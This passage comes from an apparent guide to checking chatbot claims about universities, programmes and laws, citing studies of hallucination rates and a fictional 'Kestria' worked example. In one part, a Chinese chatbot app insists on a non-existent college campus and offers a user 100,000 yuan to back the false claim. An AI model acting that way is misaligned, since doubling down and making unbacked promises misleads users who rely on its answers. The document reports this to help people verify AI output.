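It is worth writing to or calling the institution when only it knows the answer, when the register is offline or out of date, when two official records conflict, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. The question should be open. "On which public holidays will the university close in 2027?" is better than "You close for the Feast of the Two Rivers, don't you?", because a busy employee may just agree with the second. An email is easier to file than a call. After a call, the checker should note the person's name and office and ask which document the answer comes from, because staff make mistakes too.

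### Pages that repeat a model's invention

Suppose a company selling student insurance used a model to write an article called "Where to study in Kestria", and the model invented the Port Varn campus. The student's chatbot finds the article and repeats the claim. A second chatbot does the same and cites the article. The checker now has two chatbots and a web page that agree, but this is *circular confirmation*, because all three depend on one invention.

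*How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) describes a real case that began similarly. An article on an Australian tour operator's website recommended the hot springs at Weldborough, a village in Tasmania that has none. An outside marketing firm had used AI to write it. Visitors kept arriving, including a group of 24 drivers who had made a detour to see the springs. The owner of a nearby pub knew there were none, so a phone call there beforehand would have saved them the trip.

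A single web page can lead two chatbots to give the same false answer. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes publishing an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists on his little-visited website. Within 24 hours, both ChatGPT and Google were repeating it as fact. A rival journalist tried the same trick and failed. Germain thinks this was probably because other pages had mentioned his ranking by then, including his BBC article explaining that it was false.

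Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained text that a model had generated or edited in August 2026. They sampled pages with at least 500 characters of text and corrected for the detection software's errors. The share was 29.5% for .com addresses, 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. It was higher on sites that other sites rarely link to (27.5%) than on the most linked sites (11.6%). The rarely linked sites include those of small businesses and local organisations, which may be the only sites that mention a minor institution.

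These figures support placing official pages above commercial ones, but the .gov and .edu endings belong almost entirely to American bodies, so the low shares may not hold for a ministry in Ghana. Text that a model wrote or edited also isn't necessarily false. If the Council's staff used a model to edit their guidance, the Council is still responsible for it.

Chatbots cite such pages too. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots and ran the cited pages through a detector, which classified about 16% of the readable pages as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true share may be higher, because the detector missed about three in ten articles from sites known for AI-written content. All the questions were in English and relevant to the United States, so the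 share for a small country could be quite different.

To avoid circular confirmation, the checker tries to trace each page's information back to a document from the authority. If the search ends at a page that cites no source, that page doesn't count as confirmation, however many others repeat it. Pages from before 2022 are very unlikely to have been written by a model, but they are more likely to be outdated.

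### Lateral reading

*Lateral reading* means leaving an unfamiliar page and opening new tabs to find out who is behind it and what others say about it. In vertical reading, the reader stays on the page and judges it by its design, references or "About" section, all of which a model can now produce in seconds.

The term comes from research by Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, described in Stanford University's *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* (2017). They watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 students assess websites. One task was to compare the site of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional body for pediatricians, with that of the American College of Pediatricians, a small advocacy group. The fact-checkers left the sites and quickly identified the advocacy group's position. Most of the historians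 judged both sites reliable, and the students overwhelmingly preferred the advocacy group's site. The fact-checkers also looked through the search results before choosing one, a habit the researchers call *click restraint*.

That study shows how a few skilled people work, but not whether others can learn to do the same. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of teaching people to assess sources. Trained groups outperformed control groups by an average of 0.42 standard deviations, a small to moderate gain. Lateral reading had the highest average, at 0.55, but the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small harm to a very large benefit. Across all methods, training improved search behaviour (0.51) more than judgements of credibility (0.29).

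The gains may also fade. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised trial with 2,666 German adults. Training in lateral reading and training in searching for specific claims both brought small improvements, but after two weeks the trained groups were no longer distinguishable from the control group, partly because every group had improved. Someone who checks answers regularly is therefore better off following a written procedure than relying on their memory of a course.

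People who searched online to assess a false news article became 6 to 11 percentage points more likely to believe it in five experiments by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. The wording of the search appears to matter. When people pasted in the article's headline or address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article about an "engineered famine", 63% of searches using that phrase returned an unreliable site, while none using "famine" alone did. This doesn't prove that the wording misled anyone, since people who paste headlines also tend to have weaker digital skills.

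The experiments concerned news, but the same precaution makes sense for institutions. Searching for "Ostrel University Port Varn campus" will favour pages that repeat the invented campus, whereas searching for "Kestria register of university teaching sites" leads towards the record. Readers can then use lateral reading to confirm that the register belongs to the Council, for example by reaching it through a link on the government's main site. Lateral reading can't replace the register, because a trustworthy source may still be out of date.

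### Verdicts for the ten claims

The table gives the result for Kestria. An asterisk marks the claims that the student's decision depends on.

| Claim | Record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrel University offers a nursing degree | Council's register of degrees | Supported |
| The degree has accreditation* | Same register, valid until August 2030 | Supported |
| The degree takes three years | Same register | Supported |
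| The university teaches it at Port Varn* | Council's register of teaching sites, which lists only the capital | Refuted: invention |
| The tuition cap for a student starting in 2027 is 1,200 crowns a year* | Student Fees Act, amended from 1 January 2026: 1,500 crowns | Refuted: outdated |
| The Student Fees Act sets the cap | The act itself | Supported |
| Students who withdraw within 30 days get all their fees back* | Student Fees Regulations and the university's terms: 14 days | Refuted: the 30-day rule is a neighbouring country's |
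| The feast is a public holiday in Kestria | Public Holidays Act | Supported |
| The university will close for the feast in 2027 | Registrar's email, 3 December 2026 | Supported |
| The feast falls on 14 April 2027 | None yet; the synod sets the date each January | Unresolved |

Six of the ten claims check out, or 60%. Leaving out the unresolved date makes it six of nine, or 67%. Only one of the five sentences checks out as a whole, and of the four claims that matter to the student, only the one about accreditation does. Checkers who report a percentage should therefore state what they counted. Another checker might split the answer into eight claims or twelve, which is one reason two careful people can get different percentages.

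Each entry in the checker's notes should include the date of the check and, for a law, the date from which the cited version applies. A saved copy of the record is also useful because web pages change. For example, Deloitte replaced its July 2025 report with a corrected version that September, so a link no longer led to the original text. For the feast, the notes should also include a reminder to check the date again in January, after the synod has announced it.

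## Checking claims about universities and their programmes

On 29 June 2025, a man in China asked a chatbot app about applying to a vocational college in Yunnan province, and the app described a campus that the college doesn't have. When he objected, the app repeated that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan (about 14,400 dollars) if the information was wrong. It admitted the error only after he gave it admissions information from the college's website, and then suggested that he sue for compensation at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

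The court dismissed the claim. Song and Wu (2026) explain its reasons in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, an article in the court newspaper *People's Court Daily*. The offer of money didn't bind the developer, because a program can't make legal commitments and the developer had never agreed to honour its output. The judges also classed the app as a service rather than a product, so the developer was liable only if it was at fault. They found no fault, because the developer had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen, and had used retrieval and other standard techniques to reduce errors. The user said he had missed a chance to apply, but he offered no evidence, and the judges concluded that the invented campus hadn't materially affected his choice.

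Accounts of the case disagree about when the court dismissed it. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, puts the dismissal in January 2026. But CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) cites the court's notice of 29 December 2025, which announced that the judgment had already taken effect, so the dismissal can't have come after that date.

A page from the college settled the man's dispute with the app after arguing had failed. Applicants in China can't count on compensation for such errors. Even an applicant who did lose a place might fail in court, because the lack of fault was enough to defeat this man's claim.

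### A test with international students' questions

One lawsuit does not show how common such errors are. Daitx and Amar (2025), in *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, tested 14 model set-ups on the kind of questions students bring to ApplyBoard, a company that helps people apply to universities abroad. The questions cover visas, admissions, scholarships and deadlines, and many involve several of these topics.

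The researchers graded answers as correct, partial or wrong under two conditions. In one, the models had no documents, and the grade depended on whether the answer addressed the right subject and covered the essentials. In the other, the models received a dated set of government pages, university requirements and ApplyBoard articles, and an AI judge compared their answers with those references. An answer about visa rules in two countries would be graded partial if it was right about one and vague about the other.

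Some partial answers could do serious harm. One of the paper's examples is a list of study permit documents that leaves out proof of funds. It counts as partial, but a student who followed it might well not get the permit.

GPT-5 and o4-mini were among the most accurate models. Daitx and Amar also set out to find what fractions of the faulty answers were incomplete or contained invented content, but they do not give these figures. They do report how far the answers went beyond the question and the references. The table shows six of the 14 set-ups.

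| Model | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Relevance (higher is better) | Unsupported segments (lower is better) | Overall hallucination score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| o4-mini | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
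| GPT-OSS 20b | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

GPT-5's overall score of 0.27 seems to be an average of the other three measures, so it doesn't mean that 27% of its statements were false. The paper doesn't give a formula, but every model's score is within 0.03 of that average once the first two measures are reversed so that lower is better. If so, a third of the score reflects how far an answer strays from the question, not whether it is true. Under the other two measures, any statement that the references don't support counts against the model, even if it is true.

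The closest evidence on invented content comes from o4-mini, which was among the most accurate models but had the second-worst hallucination score. This suggests that an answer can get the main point right and still add unsupported details, typically a document or condition that the references didn't mention. A checker should therefore look up every requirement in an answer, even those that seem harmless, because a student can spend money and wait weeks for a certificate they don't need.

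Some of the models came in a "thinking" version, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Thinking lowered GPT-5's faithfulness from 0.67 to 0.60 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.84 to 0.77. But in all five pairs of models, the thinking version's share of unsupported segments was equal to or smaller than the ordinary version's. Because the two measures conflict, it is unclear from this test whether thinking makes a model a safer adviser.

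Both researchers work for ApplyBoard, and they graded answers partly against the company's own articles. The company stands to gain if readers conclude that chatbots need its data, though it had no obvious reason to favour one model over another. The paper doesn't give the number of questions, which come from an internal collection, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. For the hallucination scores, the models were given the right documents, which an ordinary chatbot has to find first.

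### How many applicants use AI

In China, students apply to university within days of getting their results in the *gaokao*, the national entrance exam. According to figures from the research firm iiMedia, cited in *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026), about 78% of candidates had used AI to look up universities or draft an application plan, and more than 60% of parents regarded its recommendations as a key reference. The firm expected more than 92 million people to use AI application tools in 2026. Only 12.9 million registered for the exam, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026), so the 92 million must include many parents and younger pupils, or count some people more than once.

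Estimates for other countries vary with what the survey asked:

- UCAS's *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026), from the British university application service, found that 48% of the AI users it surveyed had explored higher education with AI.
- In the United States, a survey by the education company EAB put the share of high school students using AI in their college search at 46%, up from 26% in spring 2025. It also found that 18% had dropped a college because of something in AI-generated search results.
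- ICEF Monitor (2026) gives a much lower figure for newly enrolled international students, 17% of whom reported using AI in their search.
- AI had influenced the university decisions of nearly a quarter of students at international schools, according to Seith (2026), in *How AI is influencing students’ university decisions*.

In the UCAS survey, 73% of students who used AI said it had given them wrong information, though the question wasn't only about universities.

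Chinese education experts warned in June 2026 that relying too much on AI could lead to ill-informed choices and a surge in similar applications (CNA, *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications*, 2026). Even if every answer were accurate, tools that recommend the same universities to students with the same scores would make them compete for the same places. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator, told Zhang that AI sometimes makes up majors or whole programmes. A teacher in Tianjin told Xinhua that the tools may miss the latest guidance and misunderstand application rules. None of them estimated how often these errors occur.

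A second opinion on a chatbot's answer may also come from a chatbot. *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) describes a ride-hailing driver who couldn't afford a consultant and used several chatbots to help his son choose. Paying for advice might not have helped. Sixth Tone's *Gaokao Results Trigger Wave of College Admissions Scams* (2026) describes an investigation by the state broadcaster CCTV into consultants who charge 4,000 yuan or more, some of whom relied on free chatbots for the "expert" advice they gave in livestreams.

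### Which record settles which claim

The table lists the main records for each type of claim.

| Claim | Kind of record | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The institution exists and may award degrees | National register of institutions | Office for Students Register (England); Ministry of Education list of higher education institutions (China); Estonian Education Information System |
| The programme runs this year, at this campus and in this language | Register of programmes, then the university's own list for the year of entry | CRICOS (Australia, for courses open to students on student visas); Irish Register of Qualifications; Estonian Education Information System |
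| The entry requirements, fees and deadlines are correct | The university's admissions rules, or a central application service | Sunshine Gaokao (China); UCAS (United Kingdom); Central Applications Office (Ireland) |
| Another country recognises the degree | The recognition body of that other country | anabin (Germany); NARIC Ireland; Chinese Service Center for Scholarly Exchange |

### Does the institution exist, and may it award degrees?

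Confirming that a college exists does not confirm that its courses lead to a degree, because many genuine colleges teach courses for another institution's degree, and such an arrangement can end while the college stays open. *A warning for students about AI from the OfS* (Ratcliffe, 2026) mentions the Irshad Trust, an English provider whose arrangement ended in 2024. The Office for Students (OfS), which regulates higher education in England, referred the trust to the consumer protection authorities over advertising that might have led students to expect a degree.

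In the United States, states generally authorise institutions to award degrees, and private agencies accredit them. A checker therefore needs both the state's records and the federal Department of Education's database of accredited institutions.

The name in the answer has to match the register exactly. China Services Info's *High school graduates warned of fake universities* gives the "China University of Posts and Telecommunications" as an example of a fake. Beijing and Nanjing each have a real University of Posts and Telecommunications, so the name looks right to anyone who half remembers either. Fraudsters chose this name deliberately, but a model could produce a similar one by accident. If the register gives an identification number or web address, the checker should compare those too.

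Software that draws on a register can still misreport it. The AI assistant on the OfS website draws only on that site and warns users that it may make errors. When Ratcliffe asked about Spurgeon's College, the assistant missed that the college had closed and that the OfS had removed it from the register. In another case, it reported a condition on a provider's approval that wasn't in the register. It also got some mergers wrong. Ratcliffe chose the questions to make a point, so his examples don't give an error rate, but they are a good reason to check the register itself even when the regulator's website offers a quicker answer.

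The register can also be wrong, so a chatbot can quote it correctly and still give a false answer. One column gives the date each institution gained the right to call itself a university. For University College London, the entry is 1826, by royal charter, but the college didn't receive a royal charter that year. Ratcliffe thinks such dates come from information that providers supplied when they first registered.

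The Office for Students decides which providers are on its register, so the register is conclusive about whether a provider is currently registered. For a founding date, such as 1826, the register is only a secondary source, and the checker needs the charter or act that created the institution. A regulator's records are also secondary sources for student numbers, former names and anything else it collects but doesn't decide.

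### Does the programme run this year, at this campus and in this language?

Programme titles follow patterns, which makes them easy to invent. Suppose a university builds its titles from six types of degree, 100 subjects and five endings, such as "with a Placement Year". That gives 3,000 plausible titles. If the university teaches 150 programmes, 95% of those titles don't exist. A model doesn't pick titles at random, but for a small college it may have little information except the pattern.

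An invented programme title is also hard to refute. A web search will probably find real programmes with the same title at other universities. If it finds none at the right university, the programme might have changed its name or be a specialisation within another degree. The university might also have paused admissions for a year or not yet published next year's list. If the original title isn't in English, the model may have translated it differently from the university. Failing to find the programme therefore doesn't prove that the model invented it.

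A reader can check a chatbot's claim about a course or campus against a list that has to be complete, such as Australia's CRICOS register. A provider may not offer a course to students on student visas unless the register includes it, and the entry also gives the locations where the provider may teach the course. If the course or the campus isn't listed, an international student can't take the course there on a student visa. Australian students can take courses that aren't on the register, so a missing entry doesn't rule out a course for them.

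In China, each province's admission plans list the majors that every university will offer to candidates from that province. A university can therefore teach a major but not offer it to a particular student. A student in Shanxi who wants to study nursing needs to know whether the university will admit nursing students from Shanxi this year, not just whether it teaches nursing.

Where no such register exists, the university's fee schedule for the year of entry is often a good substitute, because it usually lists every programme that charges fees. Another option is to type the application code into the application service, which will show which programme it belongs to, if any. A code given by the chatbot is not enough without this check, since it can be made up too.

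The campus needs a separate check because a register of institutions may list only the head office, and a university with several sites rarely teaches every programme at all of them. In the Hangzhou case, a register would have confirmed the college's name but would not have shown that the campus was invented.

A university with an English-language website may not teach in English, because many universities translate their pages for visitors. Some programmes also start in English and switch to the national language after the first year. Estonia's register lists the language of instruction for each programme. If a register doesn't list it, the checker should look for the programme's formal description or course list, which is harder to misread than a marketing page.

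### Entry requirements, fees and deadlines

The university is usually the authority on these claims, but there may be no central list that records changes. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes how requirements and deadlines in the United States vary between institutions, which often update them without central notice. A general chatbot may have been trained on versions of the same page from several different years. *Enhancing Admission Inquiry Responses with Fine-Tuned Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that developers don't train such models specifically on a university's admissions policies.

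Many questions that applicants ask have no single answer. One student in the UCAS survey asked AI for the entry requirements "for studying law at top UK universities", but each university sets its own, and they can differ for applicants with foreign qualifications. Another asked for a table of five universities that included whether the course was accredited. "Accredited" could mean that a regulator has approved the university or that a professional body accepts the degree as training for a job, and a chatbot that answers "yes" for all five may be mixing the two.

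Before checking a figure, the checker needs to know the applicant's year of entry, nationality or fee status, and existing qualifications, and whether the application is for full-time study. A fee of 9,000 pounds may be right for a local student but less than half of what an international student pays. The page that confirms the figure should state the year it applies to. If it doesn't, the checker should look for a dated document, such as the admissions regulations, or write to the admissions office.

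China's Ministry of Education runs a central service, Sunshine Gaokao, which it relaunched in June 2026 with historical admissions data from universities across the country. The service also uses AI to generate application recommendations. A checker should keep these separate from the admissions data, even when both appear on the ministry's website, because they are predictions about this year rather than records of earlier years.

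### Recognition abroad

Each country decides which foreign degrees it accepts, and it may accept a degree for one purpose but not another. No authority can grant a degree international recognition, although chatbots and universities both describe degrees as "internationally recognised". The claim can be checked only if it names a country and a purpose, as in "A graduate of this programme can enter a master's degree in Germany."

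The record is then in the destination country, even though the student's own university makes the promise. Germany's anabin database, for example, rates foreign institutions and lists many of their degrees. A good rating for an institution doesn't cover every programme it offers. Germany may still recognise a degree that isn't listed, because a graduate can apply for an individual assessment. Absence from anabin is therefore much weaker evidence than absence from CRICOS.

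Whether a degree is recognised can also depend on how the student took it. In January 2023, the Chinese Service Center for Scholarly Exchange, which certifies foreign degrees for use in China, announced that it would stop certifying those earned through online study, with some exceptions. An answer based on older pages might describe a foreign university's degree as valid in China without mentioning that the student may have to attend in person.

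Jobs that require a licence need a further check. A body such as NARIC Ireland can advise on how a foreign nursing degree compares with an Irish one, but the Nursing and Midwifery Board of Ireland decides whether the graduate can work as a nurse, and it may ask for more training or an exam. If a chatbot cites the comparison as proof that the graduate can work in an Irish hospital, the record may be genuine, but it comes from the wrong authority.

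## Checking claims about laws and regulations

When a chatbot gets the law wrong, it usually cites a law that exists. In the tests by Curran and colleagues, only 0.5% of responses named a law that didn't exist, but more than half cited the wrong provision or misdescribed the right one. A checker who only confirmed that each law was real would have caught about five of the 483 faulty responses.

### A hundred problems in three cities

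Curran and colleagues took 100 questions from a legal advice forum on Reddit, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They rewrote each question as a short scenario that didn't reveal the country. In one, a tenant is still waiting to get a security deposit back 45 days after the lease ended. They then set every scenario in each of three cities, Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

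Asking about the same practical problem in each city makes the results comparable. Tenants in all three cities, for example, need to know how long a landlord can keep a deposit. Questions taken from each city's statutes would not be comparable, because bodies of legislation differ in size, subject and arrangement. California has a single Family Code, while the models' answers for London drew on the Children Act, the Child Support Act and other laws. Comparative lawyers call the problem-based approach *functionalism*. It may not be perfectly neutral here, because people wrote the original posts with their own country's law in mind.

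The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which powered the main consumer chatbots in late 2024. Each had to answer the question, cite an exact provision and summarise it. The researchers asked every question ten times and graded the most common response. The more often that response recurred, the less likely it was to be wrong. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, looked up the cited provision and compared it with the summary. They called an error minor if the summary was right in most essential respects, and major otherwise.

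The table gives the percentage of responses with any error, and the percentage with a major error in brackets.

| Subject | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 55 (29) | 61 (41) | 79 (61) |
| Crime and traffic | 41 (11) | 55 (37) | 68 (52) |
| Family | 43 (28) | 55 (37) | 56 (37) |
| Employment | 43 (28) | 48 (33) | 41 (33) |
| All subjects | 45 (24) | 55 (37) | 61 (46) |

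In the paper's counts by subject, the headings for minor and major errors seem to be swapped. The rates printed beside the counts, which this table uses, agree with the totals for each city.

Sydney has the worst overall result but does as well as Los Angeles on employment. Employment questions there mostly fall under the Fair Work Act, a federal statute that applies across Australia, and 39% of the 33 responses that cited it contained an error. Tenancy questions fall under the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, and all 32 responses that cited that act contained an error. This fits the pattern that models know less about laws that fewer people write about. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, though, because the two acts cover different subjects and housing was also the worst subject in the other two cities.

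The lawyers graded the summary of the law, not the answer to the person's question, so these percentages don't measure how often the advice was bad. For the tenant in Los Angeles, a model correctly answered that the landlord had 21 days to return the deposit. It cited section 1950.5(g)(1) of the California Civil Code, but the rule was in (h)(1), which the lawyers counted as a minor error. A tenant could have relied on the 21 days without harm, though a letter to the landlord would have quoted the wrong subsection.

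The percentages also make Gemini look too accurate. In a quarter of cases, it answered that no written law applied, and the researchers counted those responses as free of error. Among the responses that did cite a law, 71% of Gemini's contained an error, compared with 56% of Claude's and 54% of GPT-4o's.

A reader could not have spotted these errors by looking for contradictions. The lawyers also checked whether each answer addressed the question and whether the summary of the law supported the answer, and they had doubts about only 22 of the 900 responses. When a model misdescribes a statute, it therefore tends to do so in a way that supports its answer.

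### Colombian law

Newer models still cite real laws for rules those laws don't contain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. Law students and the project's legal team wrote 1,042 questions in ten areas of law, and specialists reviewed all of them. Of the questions, 305 were multiple-choice, 682 needed a short answer and 55 described a case to analyse.

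Models scored between 57.7% (Command R) and 90.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) on the multiple-choice questions. They did much worse when they had to write the answers themselves. Two AI judges compared each written answer with an expert's, and no model averaged more than 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The score combines factual agreement with the expert's answer and similarity of meaning, so 0.45 doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were right. A valid answer in different terms can lose marks. Human grading of a sample gives a better idea of the quality. A legal expert, assisted by two students who looked up the citations, judged 41.8% of the sampled answers useful to a practising lawyer, while a separate AI judge considered only 8.8% useful.

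Manrique and colleagues also measured how directly each answer addressed the question. The models did well, with averages between 0.73 and 0.82, but relevance was almost unrelated to correctness (a correlation of 0.08 across 11,055 answers). Checkers therefore shouldn't be less careful with an answer because it is fluent and to the point.

In answers to 350 of the questions, the models cited 5,140 laws, articles or other numbered norms. An AI judge found that 53.2% of the citations were correct, 45.2% were to a real norm that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% were to a norm that didn't exist. The human reviewers agreed with the judge in 91% of the cases they checked.

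GPT-5.4, the best model, got 90.3% of its citations right, while Nemotron 49B got only 23.1% right. GPT-5.4 was also the AI judge, but comparison with the human grades showed that it graded its own answers more harshly than those of most other models.

Models did worst on questions that asked for one exact fact. Four of the ten hardest written questions asked which article of a 2022 law on conciliation (a way of settling disputes out of court) contained a particular rule. Among the ten areas of law, administrative law, which covers disputes with public bodies, had the lowest scores for written answers and tied for the lowest in multiple choice.

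Polling several models didn't help. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions right, less than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

Citations of court decisions need even more care than citations of statutes. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of their references to laws.

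### Voting rules in ten American states

A model with web search can look up the current rule, which ought to reduce such errors. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, tested six models with search switched on. In June 2026, the researchers asked 15 questions of the kind ordinary voters have about each of ten US states, once in English and once in Spanish. They had already used official sources to write a full answer to every question, including the deadlines, exceptions and expected changes. Seven analysts then graded the responses with the help of a language model.

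In English, 71% of responses were accurate and complete. Another 16% were accurate but left out something a voter could need to cast a valid ballot, such as a required step. About 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%.

Many of the worst errors came from rules that had recently changed.

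| State | What models answered | The rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Voters have five business days after Election Day to resolve a problem with their signature | Five calendar days, under a temporary law for 2024 to 2026 |
| Minnesota | The witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over can be the witness |
| Pennsylvania | A missing or wrong date on the envelope is enough to invalidate a postal ballot | It is not enough, because of a court ruling in 2025 |

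Every model except Gemini gave Arizona's old deadline of five business days after the election, which a temporary law had changed to five calendar days. Election Day was Tuesday 3 November, so the new deadline was Sunday the 8th, and a voter who relied on the old one, Tuesday the 10th, could have been two days late. The answer would also have been hard to doubt, since it came from a real Arizona statute and was correct until the law changed.

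Models were more likely to mention an exception when researchers asked about the requirement directly. Utah's postal ballots have a space for four digits from an identity document, but officials can count a ballot without them if they can verify the signature. When the question was about the four digits, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. When researchers asked three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 responses mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the alternative. If a chatbot mentions a requirement in passing, it is therefore worth asking about that requirement directly.

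Every model did worse in Spanish. Only 55% of Spanish responses were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points fewer than in English. Nearly two-thirds of that drop came from responses that were correct but incomplete. The Spanish responses were at least as long as the English ones, so readers could not tell from the length that something was missing. The share of responses that were outdated or wrong also rose, from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. The models gave full answers to 77% of the English questions about whether people could vote by post, but to only 42% of the Spanish ones.

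A lack of links was a bad sign, since only about a third of the responses without them were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish. But links to government websites didn't guarantee a better answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, and government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations but only 38% of Gemini's.

The results probably overstate the error rate for American voters in general, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent changes, court cases or disputes over their elections. They also asked each question only once and tested five of the six models through developers' interfaces, where answers can differ from those in the consumer apps.

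Some of the apps have also changed since then. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October 2026 that ChatGPT now included voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials. The June results don't show how well this works. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that, in a separate test, ChatGPT and Google's AI led voters to authoritative information less than half the time.

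### Earlier tests and what has happened since

The best-known early error rates for language models on legal questions come from American case law. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a sample of 15,000 federal court decisions, with questions such as who wrote the opinion and whether it affirmed the lower court's ruling. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. Both models are long out of date, so these rates don't describe current models.

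Dahl and colleagues found two problems with language models that still matter to a checker. The models tended to answer "yes" when asked whether a case existed, even if it didn't, so a chatbot's confirmation was very weak evidence that a case was real. They also accepted false assumptions in questions. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) gives the example of asking why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court case that established a right to same-sex marriage. She didn't dissent, but a model might invent reasons why she did.

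Later models invent fewer cases, though progress hasn't been steady. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. GPT-3.5 fabricated about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier 58%, which came from questions about real cases. They also don't count real cases that the model misdescribed.

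In 933 of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, someone had cited a real authority for something it didn't support, according to a public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026). Of the 2,203 matters, 1,264 date from 2026. Commercial legal research tools that use retrieval make errors too.

Demir also tested what models do when the right case isn't among the choices. The models saw a passage from a court opinion and had to choose which of several descriptions matched the case it cited. In 1,670 questions, no description matched and the correct answer was "none". Six generative models picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better. Still, a checker who asks a chatbot which of several sections supports a claim should allow "none" as an answer, then read any section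 it chooses.

New York City's chatbot for business owners shows that official sources aren't enough to prevent errors either. The city launched it in October 2023 and promised information from more than 2,000 of its own web pages. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that the bot told businesses they could take their workers' tips and refuse cash, both illegal there. The cash rule dated from 2020, so a recent change in the law doesn't explain that error. The city added warnings, improved some answers and seemed to limit the questions the bot would answer. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had shut the bot down by 4 February 2026.

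### Six steps for checking a legal claim

These errors arise at different points between the question and the text of the law, so a checker needs to go through them in order:

1. Establish the jurisdiction and the level of government.
2. Find the act, regulation or other instrument.
3. Read the exact provision.
4. Confirm which version applies on the relevant date.
5. Look for exceptions and conditions.
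6. Look for subordinate rules, such as regulations and court rules.

*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes similar criteria for judging answers about leases, covering the legal issue, the jurisdiction and type of tenancy, the rule, and any conditions that could change the result. An answer scores lower if it reaches the right conclusion from the wrong law. This makes sense for a checker too, because a conclusion that is right by luck may be wrong for the next person who asks.

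One of the Sydney responses collected by Curran and colleagues shows how the steps work. In the question, a person facing charges for a serious crime is considering fleeing before their final court date and asks what would happen to the case. The model answered that the court could decide the case in the defendant's absence and issue an arrest warrant. It cited section 176(1) of the Crimes (Administration of Sentences) Act 1999 (NSW), which it summarised as allowing a warrant when an offender fails to appear in accordance with a "bail acknowledgment".

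#### Jurisdiction and level of government

Several governments can regulate the same activity in the same place. A shop in New York City has to follow federal, state and city law, and an answer based only on federal and state law could miss the city's rule on accepting cash. The checker should ask which level of government has the power to decide the matter, and whether a lower level can add to the rule.

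In the Sydney citation, "NSW" stands for New South Wales. State law covers most crime there, so the jurisdiction is plausible. If the charge were federal, the checker would also need to find out which federal rules applied.

#### The instrument

The checker looks for the act on the government's own legislation website and confirms that the bill passed and the law is still in force. The act's title and opening sections usually show what it covers.

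The Crimes (Administration of Sentences) Act is real, so the citation would pass a check that only looked for the act's existence. But the title suggests it may be the wrong act, because the act is about carrying out sentences and this person is still waiting for the case to end.

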